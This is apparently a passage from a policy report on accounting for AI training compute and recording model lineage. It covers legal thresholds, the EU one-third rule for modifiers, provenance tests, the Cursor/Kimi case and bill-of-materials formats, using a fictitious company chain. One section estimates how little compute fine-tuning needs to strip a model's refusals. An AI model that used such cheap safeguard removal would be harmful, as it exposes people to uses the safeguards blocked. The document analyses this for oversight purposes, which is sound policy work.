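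The European Commission counts compute differently for the two thresholds. For the lower one, only compute that directly updates the parameters counts. For the higher one, a developer should generally include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, such as compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data (training data written by a model). If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The developer need not count compute used for publicly available synthetic data, safety tests, or experiments that informed its researchers but produced nothing used in the model. It can also leave out the compute used to train a teacher model, whose outputs the new model learns from through distillation.

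California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for the models it covers. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs) or other material modification by the developer. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data or failed runs. A developer could argue that generating training data isn't part of training, and a regulator could disagree. The state's Department of Technology must review the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether outsiders can verify which models it covers.

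New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same date, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The version the New York State Senate first passed applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in compute, and to some models distilled from them. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment removed both the cost test and the provision on distillation. The amended text has the same counting rule as California's, word for word. Illinois has adopted the same threshold and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, requires large developers to undergo independent audits every year. An auditor could in principle compare a developer's count of operations with its cloud bills.

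In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) want a much broader count, because developers can exploit every exclusion. They would include discarded branches of a project, repeated calculations and the training of teacher models. They would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, as well as freely available resources that the developer had not itself recently released. Each developer would file an itemised report justifying its estimates and exemptions. The Commission's draft guidelines also counted teacher models, according to Casper and colleagues, but the final version does not.

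| Activity | EU, for the 10²⁵ threshold | California and New York | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Counts, unless it only reduces risks to society |
| Private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Failed runs | Excluded if only the lessons carry over | Not mentioned | Count |
| Training a private teacher model | Excluded | Not mentioned | Counts |

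These choices can double the result. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on training a private teacher model and 1.5 × 10²⁴ on having it write examples. A failed run takes 2 × 10²⁴, the final run 8 × 10²⁴ and fine-tuning 1 × 10²⁴. The EU count is 10.5 × 10²⁴, just over its threshold. The activities that California and New York name come to 9 × 10²⁴, while Casper and colleagues would count 18.5 × 10²⁴. Companies' published figures for "training compute" are hard to compare unless each company states what it included.

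### Compute as a proxy for capability

Regulators count training compute because larger runs have tended to produce more capable models, but CSET calls it only a "rough proxy", and the link appears to be weakening, partly because of distillation. Casper and colleagues point out that the Chinese developer DeepSeek made its V3 model partly by distilling a stronger one, R1. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the compute used to make R1. Including that compute in the count would fix this particular problem, so the example is an argument against narrow accounting more than against measuring compute.

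Compute used after training is harder to account for because the training record doesn't show it. Many models give better answers if they generate more text while working on a problem. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the model with 340 billion parameters needs about 6.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as much for one of 100,000. A billion of the long answers would take 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the compute used in training.

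*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that, as this technique and fine-tuning become more powerful, the distinction between training and running a model may stop being a reliable basis for rules. Classifiers could also become less accurate if the two kinds of work start to look alike on the chip. This is a forecast, and the tests of 2026 could still separate them well. But a job's own compute is already a weak test when a small job fine-tunes a very capable base model. Hazel's ten days come to about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP at 40 per cent of peak, a figure that doesn't measure how capable Fir's model was to begin with.

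Fixed thresholds also cover more models as developers build larger clusters. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites unnamed analysts who expect the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP to grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the analysts are right, the threshold will soon cover many models that are no longer at the frontier.

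There are better reasons to record compute than to judge models by it. A developer can estimate a training run's compute before the model exists to be tested, and an outsider can check the estimate against chip-hours. A high figure is a reason to test the model, but a low one doesn't mean the model is safe. Casper and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for cost, which would catch some projects that a compute threshold misses, such as those that rely on expensive human-written data.

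For export controls and studies of market power, compute is itself the quantity of interest rather than a proxy for something else. Chip-hours measure how much compute a company has rented, whether the chips were used to train a model or to run one.

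## Recording who fine-tuned which model

Hazel's ten days of fine-tuning took roughly 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, but that figure means little without knowing the base model. A useful record therefore includes the fine-tuner, the base model and the date as well as the compute. Who has this information depends largely on whether the fine-tuner trains a downloaded copy or pays another company to train it.

### Downloaded weights and hosted services

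Anyone who downloads Fir's weights can train them on any suitable chips without telling Fir. Only Hazel knows which version it downloaded, what data it used and which of its attempts became the finished assistant. If Hazel deletes its training logs, nobody can fully reconstruct this history from the other companies' files.

In the hosted route, the customer uploads examples and chooses a base model, and the provider does the training. The provider typically keeps the altered weights and lets the customer use them over the internet. To run the job and bill for it, the provider has to know the customer's account, the base model and the chips involved, so it can link the chain of hardware to the chain of models. When Hazel trains a downloaded copy, only Hazel can make that link. A hosting provider may still have the wrong name if its customer is a reseller.

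A hosting company can also offer training on models that other developers have released. The table shows what would happen if Hazel used each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who has the altered weights | Who can name both Hazel and the base model | What the others may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazel trains a downloaded copy on rented chips | Hazel, and later Gorse | Hazel | Elm may not know the model, and Fir may not know about Hazel |
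| Hazel uses a training service run by Fir | Fir | Fir and Hazel | Fir's cloud provider may not know about Hazel |
| Hazel pays Gorse to train Fir's model | Gorse, and perhaps Hazel | Gorse and Hazel | Fir may not know that the job took place |

The fine-tuning method also affects what is left to inspect. Full fine-tuning can change every weight and produces a new file as large as the base model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. For a square matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 100 million numbers. A LoRA of rank 8 adjusts two thin matrices of 10,000 by 8, or 160,000 numbers in all. Hazel could store these separately and add them to Fir's model whenever it runs. Gorse would then need to know the base model to run the assistant, whereas a full set of altered weights runs without any record of its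 origin.

### Declared descent on Hugging Face

Some fine-tuners publish their models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) explains that each model has a repository that keeps a history of changes. Publishers can add a model card, a document describing the model, and machine-readable details such as tags. A fine-tuner who fills these in properly gives outsiders the name of the base model and a dated record of the release.

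Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined about two million models on Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used the site's download data and human annotators. Download data can show which models are popular, but not whether anyone fine-tuned them afterwards. Annotators can add facts that publishers left out, but they could hardly do so by hand for two million models.

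Missing names matter more when one fine-tuned model becomes the base for another. If 70 per cent of publishers named the model they started from, and omissions were independent, an outsider could trace a single step 70 per cent of the time but three steps in a row only about 34 per cent (0.7³). A family tree built from these declarations would also repeat any false ones and leave out models like Hazel's assistant, which goes straight to a hosting company and never appears on a public site.

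### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, meaning the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), whose annex contains the two methods of counting compute, supply a test. A modifier becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission takes this to be the case, as an indication, when

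compute used for the modification > training compute of the original model / 3

For a base model trained with 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A fine-tuning job of 10²³ FLOP would use about 0.3 per cent of the base model's training compute, far below the threshold. Hazel's 64 chips, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, would take nearly 13 years to reach it.

Training a dense model takes compute C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves P unchanged, so a modifier crosses the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means more than five trillion. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a larger model.

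A fixed threshold applies when a modifier can't be expected to know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original presents systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it is an ordinary general-purpose model. This can be far lower than the relative threshold, as these invented cases show.

| Original model | Does the modifier know its compute? | Line for the modification | Does a job of 10²³ FLOP cross it? |
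|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, systemic risk | Yes | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, systemic risk | No | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, no systemic risk | Yes | 2 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, no systemic risk | No | 3.3 × 10²² | Yes |

In the last two rows, the same fine-tuning job is at a twentieth of the threshold if the fine-tuner knows the original model's training compute, and at three times the threshold if it doesn't. Fine-tuners therefore have a reason to ask for that figure, and a developer that wants others to build on its model has a reason to publish it. The number of parameters is easy to find in a downloaded model, so publishing the number of training tokens would often be enough to let fine-tuners estimate the compute.

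A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and data. If the original model presents systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks. The notification should give the compute in FLOP to two significant figures and explain how the company estimated it. This would be an unusually precise record of a fine-tuning job, but the public wouldn't see it, because companies submit notifications through a confidential platform, according to the Commission's web page on the guidelines, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

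Two companies can also reach the systemic-risk threshold together. Suppose the original developer used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another company adds 3 × 10²⁴. The addition is more than a third of the original, so the second company becomes a provider. It must also count the original training, because it started from those weights. Its total is therefore 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. If three companies in turn each add 20 per cent, no single addition exceeds a third, and the guidelines don't explain whether to add them together.

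With hosted fine-tuning, it can be unclear who modified the model. The Commission would decide this case by case, and control of the weights may be an important factor. If Fir trains the altered model and keeps it on its own service, Fir might count as the modifier even though Hazel supplied the examples. The new version would then presumably be part of Fir's existing model, and there would be no new provider.

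The guidelines date from 18 July 2025. They are not legally binding, but the European Commission uses them in enforcement, and it has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, probably by mistake, since the Commission gives 2025 on its download page. The Commission's *General FAQ* also describes the one-third threshold and adds that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

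The fixed line would change if the Commission updated the 10²⁵ threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to do so, but that it had not committed to an update. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would raise the fixed line for systemic-risk models from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but would not change the line for a fine-tuner that knew such a model's original compute.

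### Cheap changes that matter for safety

Removing a model's safeguards may take very little compute. Suppose a fine-tuner trains a model with 340 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each, to make it answer requests that it would otherwise refuse. The job takes about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a ten-millionth of the EU line for a base model trained with 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One H100 running at 40 per cent of peak would finish it in about 43 minutes, for roughly two dollars at Elm's price of $3 per chip-hour. Real attempts may need more examples and several tries, but even a thousand times as much compute would be far below the line.

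*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives reasons to doubt that compute can measure how much a model has changed. Adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them, so equal amounts of compute can have very different effects. Methods such as LoRA reduce the compute needed to produce a given change. Quantisation, storing the weights less precisely, can alter a model's behaviour without any training. The researchers conclude that regulators would need experiments to establish how well compute predicts changes in behaviour. The Commission's one-third threshold depends on an expectation that modifications of this size will change a model significantly, but its guidelines cite no such experiments.

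Pacchiardi and colleagues would rather compare the behaviour of the two models directly. One option is to give both the same multiple-choice questions and calculate

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

In the simplest version, A is the share of questions on which the models choose the same answer, and E is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each is right. The formula discounts E so that two good models don't score highly just because both are usually right. A κ of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than two independent models would. Suppose each question has four options, both models get 80 per cent right, and they agree on 90 per cent. E is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 0.65, and κ is about 0.71.

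The result depends on the questions. A fine-tuned model that has lost its safeguards might answer ordinary school and university questions as before, so κ would stay close to 1. Regulators could add questions on dangerous subjects, but they would still have to decide how low the score must be for a model to count as new. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to compare broader profiles of what the models can do, because these depend less on the choice of test. Either method requires access to both models, whereas a fine-tuner can add up its compute without testing anything.

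The line is meant only to decide who takes on a provider's duties. The Commission doesn't want those duties to apply to every small modification. It also argues that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the systemic risk, which implies that the developer should foresee more of the effects of smaller ones. This division of work is reasonable when the developer runs the fine-tuning service and can check the examples and test the result. It works less well for downloaded weights, because the developer can't see the change or withdraw the copy.

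Responsibility for modifications below the line is also unclear. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, finds nothing in the Act or the guidelines on who must ensure they comply. A fine-tuner like Hazel doesn't have to file anything under this rule, so a two-dollar change to downloaded weights may leave no record outside the fine-tuner's own computers. A register meant to catch dangerous modifications would need another trigger, such as the base model's capabilities or changes to its safeguards.

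### Testing whether one model comes from another

If a company doesn't disclose the base model, outsiders can look for traces of it in the fine-tuned model's answers. The test described earlier for Ivy's service checks whether two services run the same model, but fine-tuning deliberately changes the base model. A test for whether one model was fine-tuned from another therefore has to look for a partial resemblance that unrelated models don't share.

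*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that requires only sending prompts and reading the outputs. The tester compares how similar the suspect's outputs are to those of its supposed parent and to those of a group of unrelated models. Suppose the tester sends 1,000 unfinished sentences to several models. The suspect continues 620 of them with the same word as Fir's model, the supposed parent, but only 500 with the same word as the most similar unrelated model. If the suspect were equally similar to both, a gap this large would arise less than once in a million tests.

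Nikolić and colleagues tried their test on two benchmarks with more than 600 models in total. When it identified one model as derived from another, it was right 90 to 95 per cent of the time. It found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models. The models had between 30 million and 4 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for frontier models a hundred times larger. A larger share of the matches it reported would also be wrong in a group where few models were derived from the suspected parent.

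An investigator who doesn't have a particular parent model in mind must compare the suspect model with many candidates. When the EU guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might have been, according to The Stack. If each comparison had a 5 per cent chance of a false match, checking all 327 would produce about 16 false matches. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) instead controls the error rate for the search as a whole. Its method returns a set of likely relatives, chosen because they resemble the suspect more than expected. The investigator sets in advance the level of confidence that the set contains all the true relatives.

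Such a guarantee can cover only models on the list, so the method can't identify the real parent if it is a private model that nobody outside its developer can query. Similarity also doesn't show which of two models came from the other, or whether both came from a third. Distillation might also make two models similar, even if the company doing it never had the other model's weights. Release dates and the developers' own files can help distinguish these explanations.

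Even a correct match only links two models. It doesn't show who did the fine-tuning, when, on whose chips or with how much compute, all of which a compute record should contain. It also can't show whether the fine-tuner had permission.

### Cursor's Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes a programming tool, launched a coding model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. The announcement didn't mention that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A developer soon found an internal model name beginning "kimi-k2p5-rl" in the tool's settings, where "rl" presumably stood for reinforcement learning.

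Moonshot confirmed the connection in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced on 20 March. The company congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 had provided "the foundation". It added that Cursor used the model through a training and inference platform hosted by another company, Fireworks, under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor confirmed the base model after users pressed it for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that leaving Kimi out of the announcement was a mistake.

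Several companies knew that Cursor's Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but its users did not. Fireworks must have known which model it was training and for which customer. Kimi K2.5's licence requires products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to credit the model prominently, and Cursor reportedly earned about $2 billion a year. But Moonshot said the arrangement was authorised, and outsiders can't tell whether the partnership had different terms on attribution.

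According to Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president whom eWeek cites, the base model accounted for roughly 25 per cent of all the compute that went into Composer 2. Cursor's own training would then have used three times as much compute as the base model's training, or nine times the EU's one-third threshold. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead says that a quarter of the pretraining came from the base. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of general data. Cursor's share of the total compute would then be at least as large, because its reinforcement learning would add to its share of the pretraining.

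On either account, Cursor appears to be a provider under the EU guidelines if Composer 2 is on the EU market and counts as a general-purpose model. Composer 2 is therefore probably an exception to the Commission's view in 2025 that few modifications would meet the test. If the figure of a quarter refers to all the compute, and Kimi K2.5 itself took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the combined total would also exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. Even as a provider, Cursor might not have had to name Kimi in its announcement, because much of what a provider must document goes to officials or to companies that build on the model.

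*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi K2.5. Cursor's own training accounted for 85 per cent of Composer 2.5's total compute, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter. That is more than five times the compute used to train the base model. To check either percentage, an auditor would need Moonshot's figure for the original training and records of the chip-hours Cursor used, including those at Fireworks.

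## Data formats that could carry the records

An auditor could check Cursor's claims about Composer 2 more easily if Cursor, Moonshot and Fireworks used the same identifier for the base model, counted compute in the same unit and recorded which jobs went into each model. A data standard sets these conventions in advance. Published formats already set such conventions for software components, AI models and computer hardware, but the main ones have no field for who supplied rented compute.

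### What a standard has to specify

A company needs an identifier that stays the same when its name changes. Megaspeed began as 7Road International, so a search for one name would miss records filed under the other. A registered code such as the legal entity identifier avoids this. A building needs its own number as well as an address, because one campus may contain several data centres. A chip can be identified by its serial number or, better, by the secret key inside it.

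A model's identifier can be a hash, a short string that a program calculates from the model's file. Anyone with the same file gets the same hash, but changing a single weight produces a completely different one. Gorse could use a hash to confirm that it is running the exact file Hazel trained. But the hash wouldn't show that Hazel started from Fir's model, because the two models' hashes have nothing in common. The hash would also change if Gorse stored the weights less precisely to save memory. The record therefore needs separate entries for the base model and each converted copy. An assistant made with LoRA needs two hashes, one for the base model and one for the small added matrices.

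Events need definitions too. Elm might date Hazel's rental from the signing of the contract, the start of billing or Hazel's first login, and these could fall in different months. Records of chip-hours also have to include the chip model, because at peak speed a B200 does more than twice as much computation per hour as an H100. A figure in FLOP needs a label showing whether it is an estimate or an upper limit, since the two differ by a factor of 2.5 for Hazel's job.

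Records of the same chip-hours need to share an identifier, such as a rental number, so that researchers don't count the hours more than once. If Dogwood, Elm and Hazel each report Hazel's 15,360 chip-hours without a shared identifier, a researcher who adds up their reports gets 46,080.

Companies also need a way to correct mistakes. Suppose eight of Hazel's 64 chips failed halfway through the ten days and Elm noticed only when it prepared a refund. The true total would be 14,400 chip-hours. Elm should issue a new version of the record with a new date and keep the old one, so that anyone who used the first figure can see what changed. A digital signature on each version would show who issued it and reveal any later tampering, though Elm could still sign a false figure.

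### What software bills of materials have achieved

Software companies already exchange records of this kind. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, including the components inside those components. When someone finds a security flaw in a widely used component, a company can search its SBOMs for that component instead of asking every supplier.

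The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration published the first list of minimum fields for a software bill of materials in July 2021. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a revised draft in August 2025 and a final replacement, written with 17 partner agencies, in July 2026. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) has 17 data fields, ten of them new. The new fields include a signature, a hash for each component, a version number for the bill and the name of the tool that produced it.

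Another new field records the stage at which the author made the bill, because a list made from source code can differ from one made by analysing the finished program. A compute record would need a similar field. Elm's contract might entitle Hazel to 64 chips for ten days, while Hazel's training log shows it used them for nine. Both figures would be correct, but a reader would need to know which document each came from.

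CISA's list doesn't require anyone to produce an SBOM, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to do so. *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo for the Institute for Security and Technology (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), gives some measures of how far the idea has spread. More than 24 commercial and open-source products signed up for a CISA showcase of SBOM tools in 2024, and one company's tracker listed 88 SBOM-related standards and regulations in June 2026. These numbers show that a market and a body of rules exist, but they don't measure how many programs come with an accurate SBOM.

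Even simple fields have caused problems. The 2021 list included a "supplier name" field, which CISA found ambiguous in practice, particularly for software distributors. Some authors could enter the company that wrote a component, and others the company that passed it on. CISA replaced the field with "component producer" and expects some ambiguity to remain. According to Friedman and Leiserson, problems with software names and identifiers have filled several technical papers.

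CISA's solution wouldn't work for compute. A company looking for a security flaw mainly needs to know who wrote the component, so it can do without the distributor's name. But a record of computing time that named only Dogwood as the producer would leave out Elm, the only link to Hazel.

Two of CISA's other rules would carry over well. If a field is empty, the author should state whether the information is unknown or withheld. An inspector would respond differently if Elm didn't know who owned Hazel than if it knew and refused to say. CISA also wants a bill to cover all components, with no limit on depth, so that a recipient can conclude that an unlisted component isn't in the program. Elm's rental records would have to be just as complete before an inspector could conclude that an unlisted company had rented nothing.

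Bills of materials work less well for software that runs on someone else's machines. CISA notes that such software changes often and that its producer and operator share responsibility for it. Hosted AI models have the same problem. Gorse could move Hazel's assistant to other chips overnight, and a bill Hazel issued the day before would be out of date.

### Bills of materials for AI

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published *SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements*, which extends these bills to AI systems. Cybersecurity agencies from the seven countries wrote it with the European Commission. It lists 50 elements in seven groups, which cover the bill itself, the system, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

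Hazel could record most of the model chain with these elements. The bill would contain the assistant's name, version, hash and date of last update. The lineage entry would list Fir's model as the one Hazel fine-tuned, and it can also list a model used for distillation. If Ivy resold access to the assistant, Ivy's bill could list Hazel's service, because the data flow element includes connections to external services.

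The bill has no place for the 64 rented chips that trained Hazel's assistant, or for Elm. The infrastructure group has an element for hardware, but it links to a list of the components on which the system is deployed. For the assistant, these are the chips Gorse runs it on. An element on training links to documents about the techniques used, such as reinforcement learning. Those documents might mention the compute, but the working group doesn't ask for it.

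The G7 and CISA lists also differ on whom to name as producer. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group allows several producers for one model, including the companies that did the original training and the fine-tuning, while CISA wants exactly one for each component. Under the G7 text, the bill for Hazel's assistant would name both Fir and Hazel as producers. Under CISA's, it would name only Hazel and record Fir's model as a separate component. Either method works, but a program that searched for everything "produced by Fir" would find the assistant only in a bill that followed the G7 text.

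Friedman and Leiserson doubt that the G7 list can serve as a minimum. They count 48 elements, none of them mandatory. Some, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that two companies could fill them in quite differently. They also object that the working group didn't consult widely enough. They credit much of the original SBOM list's influence to the open process that produced it, which included software companies, open-source developers and security researchers.

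Friedman and Leiserson's own proposal is shorter. For a model, it has fields for name, version, identifiers, hash, licence, supplier, origin, lineage and supporting documents. The supplier is the company from which someone obtained the model, and the origin is the organisation that first created, trained or published it. Tracing a chain of resellers requires this distinction, and a compute record could copy it by naming both the company that rented out the chips and the company that owns them. Their proposal has no field for compute, though. They also warn that lineage is hard to describe precisely after extensive retraining or when someone merges several models.

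A data format specifies how to write the items on these lists to a file. The two most widely used SBOM formats are SPDX, which the Linux Foundation maintains, and CycloneDX, from the OWASP Foundation and the standards body Ecma International. Both can describe models, datasets, licences and lineage. SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6, both from 2024, also have fields for the energy used in training and fine-tuning.

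Energy is the closest either format comes to recording an amount of compute, but it isn't a good substitute because newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity. CycloneDX has a dedicated field for the company that provided the energy, but not for the company that rented Hazel the chips. Hazel could describe that company, Elm, as a service provider elsewhere in the file, or add a custom field, but other companies' software wouldn't check there unless the companies had agreed on it beforehand.

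A bill of materials lists what is in a product so that users can find faulty or dangerous parts. Compute is used to make a model but isn't part of it, which is why it is left out. A security team checking a model for a poisoned dataset, for example, has little use for the number of chip-hours.

### Formats for hardware and buildings

Other formats cover physical supply chains. Tech Against Trafficking, a coalition of technology companies that includes Microsoft, published its AI Provider Traceability Standard in March 2026. BSR, a business network that works with the coalition, lists standard-setting among its activities against human trafficking. The standard therefore helps companies comply with laws on forced labour and corporate due diligence, as Sayari's *$10T Supply Chain* (2026) explains. For example, a company importing servers into the United States may have to prove that no material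 in them came from forced labour in Xinjiang.

Sayari's *Securing the $10 Trillion AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes five types of record that AI providers and their suppliers must keep and be able to pass on. In the fictitious chain, these records would contain the following.

| Record type | What it covers | Example from the fictitious chain |
|---|---|---|
| Digital corporate record | The company behind a facility, its owners and its identifiers | Dogwood and its shareholders |
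| Digital facility record | Location, certifications and links to state-owned or restricted companies | Cedar's building |
| Hardware bill of materials or digital product passport | Components, their origin and their compliance status | One of Birch's servers |
| Digital traceability event | Dates of purchase, changes and decommissioning | Dogwood's purchase of the 125 servers |
| Digital conformity credential | A verifiable statement that a facility meets the requirements | An auditor's certificate for Birch's factory |

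Sayari sells data for this sort of compliance work, so it has an interest in making the standard seem necessary and practical. It says companies already have the data and need only connect them. But it also calls the hardware bill the record most organisations are furthest from being able to produce, which suggests some will have a lot of new work to do.

As Sayari describes them, none of the five records a rental or an amount of compute. The traceability events come closest. They follow the conventions of EPCIS, a standard for logging what happened to goods, when and where. A log that can record the purchase of a server could in principle record that Elm leased 64 of its chips to Hazel on a certain date, but someone would first have to define a rental as an event type and decide which details it must include.

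Four of the record types have near-identical names in the United Nations Transparency Protocol, a set of specifications for goods of all kinds. The European Commission lists product passports, facility records, traceability events and conformity credentials among the protocol's parts. The shared names suggest a common design, but a program written for one may not be able to read the other. The International Telecommunication Union has published a model of a product passport for computing and communications equipment that maps onto the UN version, according to UN/CEFACT's *Related Standards and Initiatives*. The Responsible Business Alliance, an industry group, is piloting an extension of the protocol for electronics and car makers that lets a company check a supplier's credentials by scanning a code.

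The table below compares these formats by the facts a record of Hazel's job would need. "No" means the format has no dedicated field for that fact.

| Fact | SPDX and CycloneDX | G7 Cybersecurity Working Group | Friedman and Leiserson | Tech Against Trafficking, as Sayari describes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the model | Yes | Yes, one or more | Yes, apart from the supplier | No |
| Base model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
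| Hash of the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chips | In CycloneDX | Only a link, for the chips that run the system | No | Yes |
| Building | No | No | No | Yes |
| Owners of a company | No | No | No | Yes |
| Supplier of rented compute | No | No | No | No |
| Amount of compute | Energy only | No | No | No |

### A minimal record for the fictitious chain

Together, the two families of formats could describe Birch's servers and Hazel's assistant in detail, but they have no entry for the ten days when the model was on the chips. The record below, invented for illustration, adds one. No standards body has proposed it. "Hardware standard" refers to the Tech Against Trafficking standard.

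| Field | Who supplies it | Existing standard that covers it | Where the chain breaks without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record number, version, date and signature | Whoever writes the entry | CISA's SBOM fields | Nobody can tell a correction from the original |
| Chip models and serial numbers | Alder and Birch | Hardware standard | Between Birch's delivery and Dogwood's racks |
| Building | Cedar | Hardware standard | Between Dogwood's chips and a place that an inspector can visit |
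| Lease number and dates | Dogwood and Elm | None | Between Dogwood and Elm's customers |
| Rental number and dates | Elm and Hazel | None | Between Elm and Hazel |
| Chip-hours | Elm | None | Nobody can check Hazel's own figure |
| FLOP and how Hazel counted them | Hazel | None | Between the hours rented and the work done |
| Final user and its ultimate parent | Hazel | Hardware standard, if extended from facilities to tenants | Between Hazel and its parent abroad |
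| Hash of the base model | Fir and Hazel | G7 list, SPDX and CycloneDX | Between Hazel's model and Fir's |
| Hash of the altered model | Hazel and Gorse | G7 list, SPDX and CycloneDX | Between the training job and the service that law firms use |

No company would have to hold the whole record. If an official wanted to know where Hazel's assistant came from, Gorse could supply the hash of the model it runs. Hazel's entry would list the same hash, along with the hash of Fir's model and the rental number. Elm could use the rental number to find the lease, Dogwood could match the lease to 64 serial numbers, and Birch could confirm that it had delivered those chips to Cedar's building. Each step depends on an identifier that two neighbouring companies have both recorded.

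No existing standard covers four of the ten rows. These four are the easiest to fill in, because Elm and Dogwood already number their contracts and count chip-hours for their invoices. The ultimate parent is probably the hardest fact to establish, and Hazel has the most reason to leave it out.

Common units would also let an official look for missing entries. Elm leases 400 chips from Dogwood, which comes to 96,000 chip-hours over the ten days of Hazel's rental. Elm's records list 15,360 for Hazel and 24,000 for Gorse. The other 56,640 were either idle or went to somebody else. If Dogwood's monitoring shows that all 400 chips were busy throughout, Elm has left out at least one customer. The official could do this check without knowing what any customer was doing.

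A dishonest company could still sign a false entry. Hazel might give the hash of a harmless model and train another one. Signatures from the hardware would make this harder. TRACE, an open specification that the Linux Foundation took on in August 2026, applies this approach to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. It creates a signed record linking the machine's environment to the software, policies and tools the agent used. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) reports that the security company OPAQUE developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and a research institute.

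TRACE records what an agent did rather than how a model was made, and its list of recorded items doesn't include an amount of compute. Still, a similar record for a training job could tie the model's hash to the machines that trained it, without anyone having to trust Hazel. Developers downloaded the TRACE software library nearly 135,000 times in its first ten weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The count suggests interest but is a poor measure of use, since automated systems often download the same library repeatedly.

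### Who issues the numbers, and who makes companies use them

The identifiers could come from one authority or, as in the UN protocol, from the companies themselves. StandICT.eu's *UN Transparency Protocol Technical Specifications* explains that each company issues its own signed records and a reader follows the links between them, with no central authority or data store. Dogwood could keep its customer list on its own computers and show each reader only the entries they were entitled to see. But if Elm went out of business and shut down its servers, the links through Elm would stop working.

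A government could instead assign a number to every data centre and cluster on its territory and require providers to use it. The numbers would be consistent and would outlast any one company. But the government would also have a fairly complete map of the country's compute, which some providers and their foreign customers would dislike. Rentals also cross borders, so a chain with chips in Malaysia, a reseller in Singapore and a parent company in China would need either an international numbering system or a table that translated between national ones.

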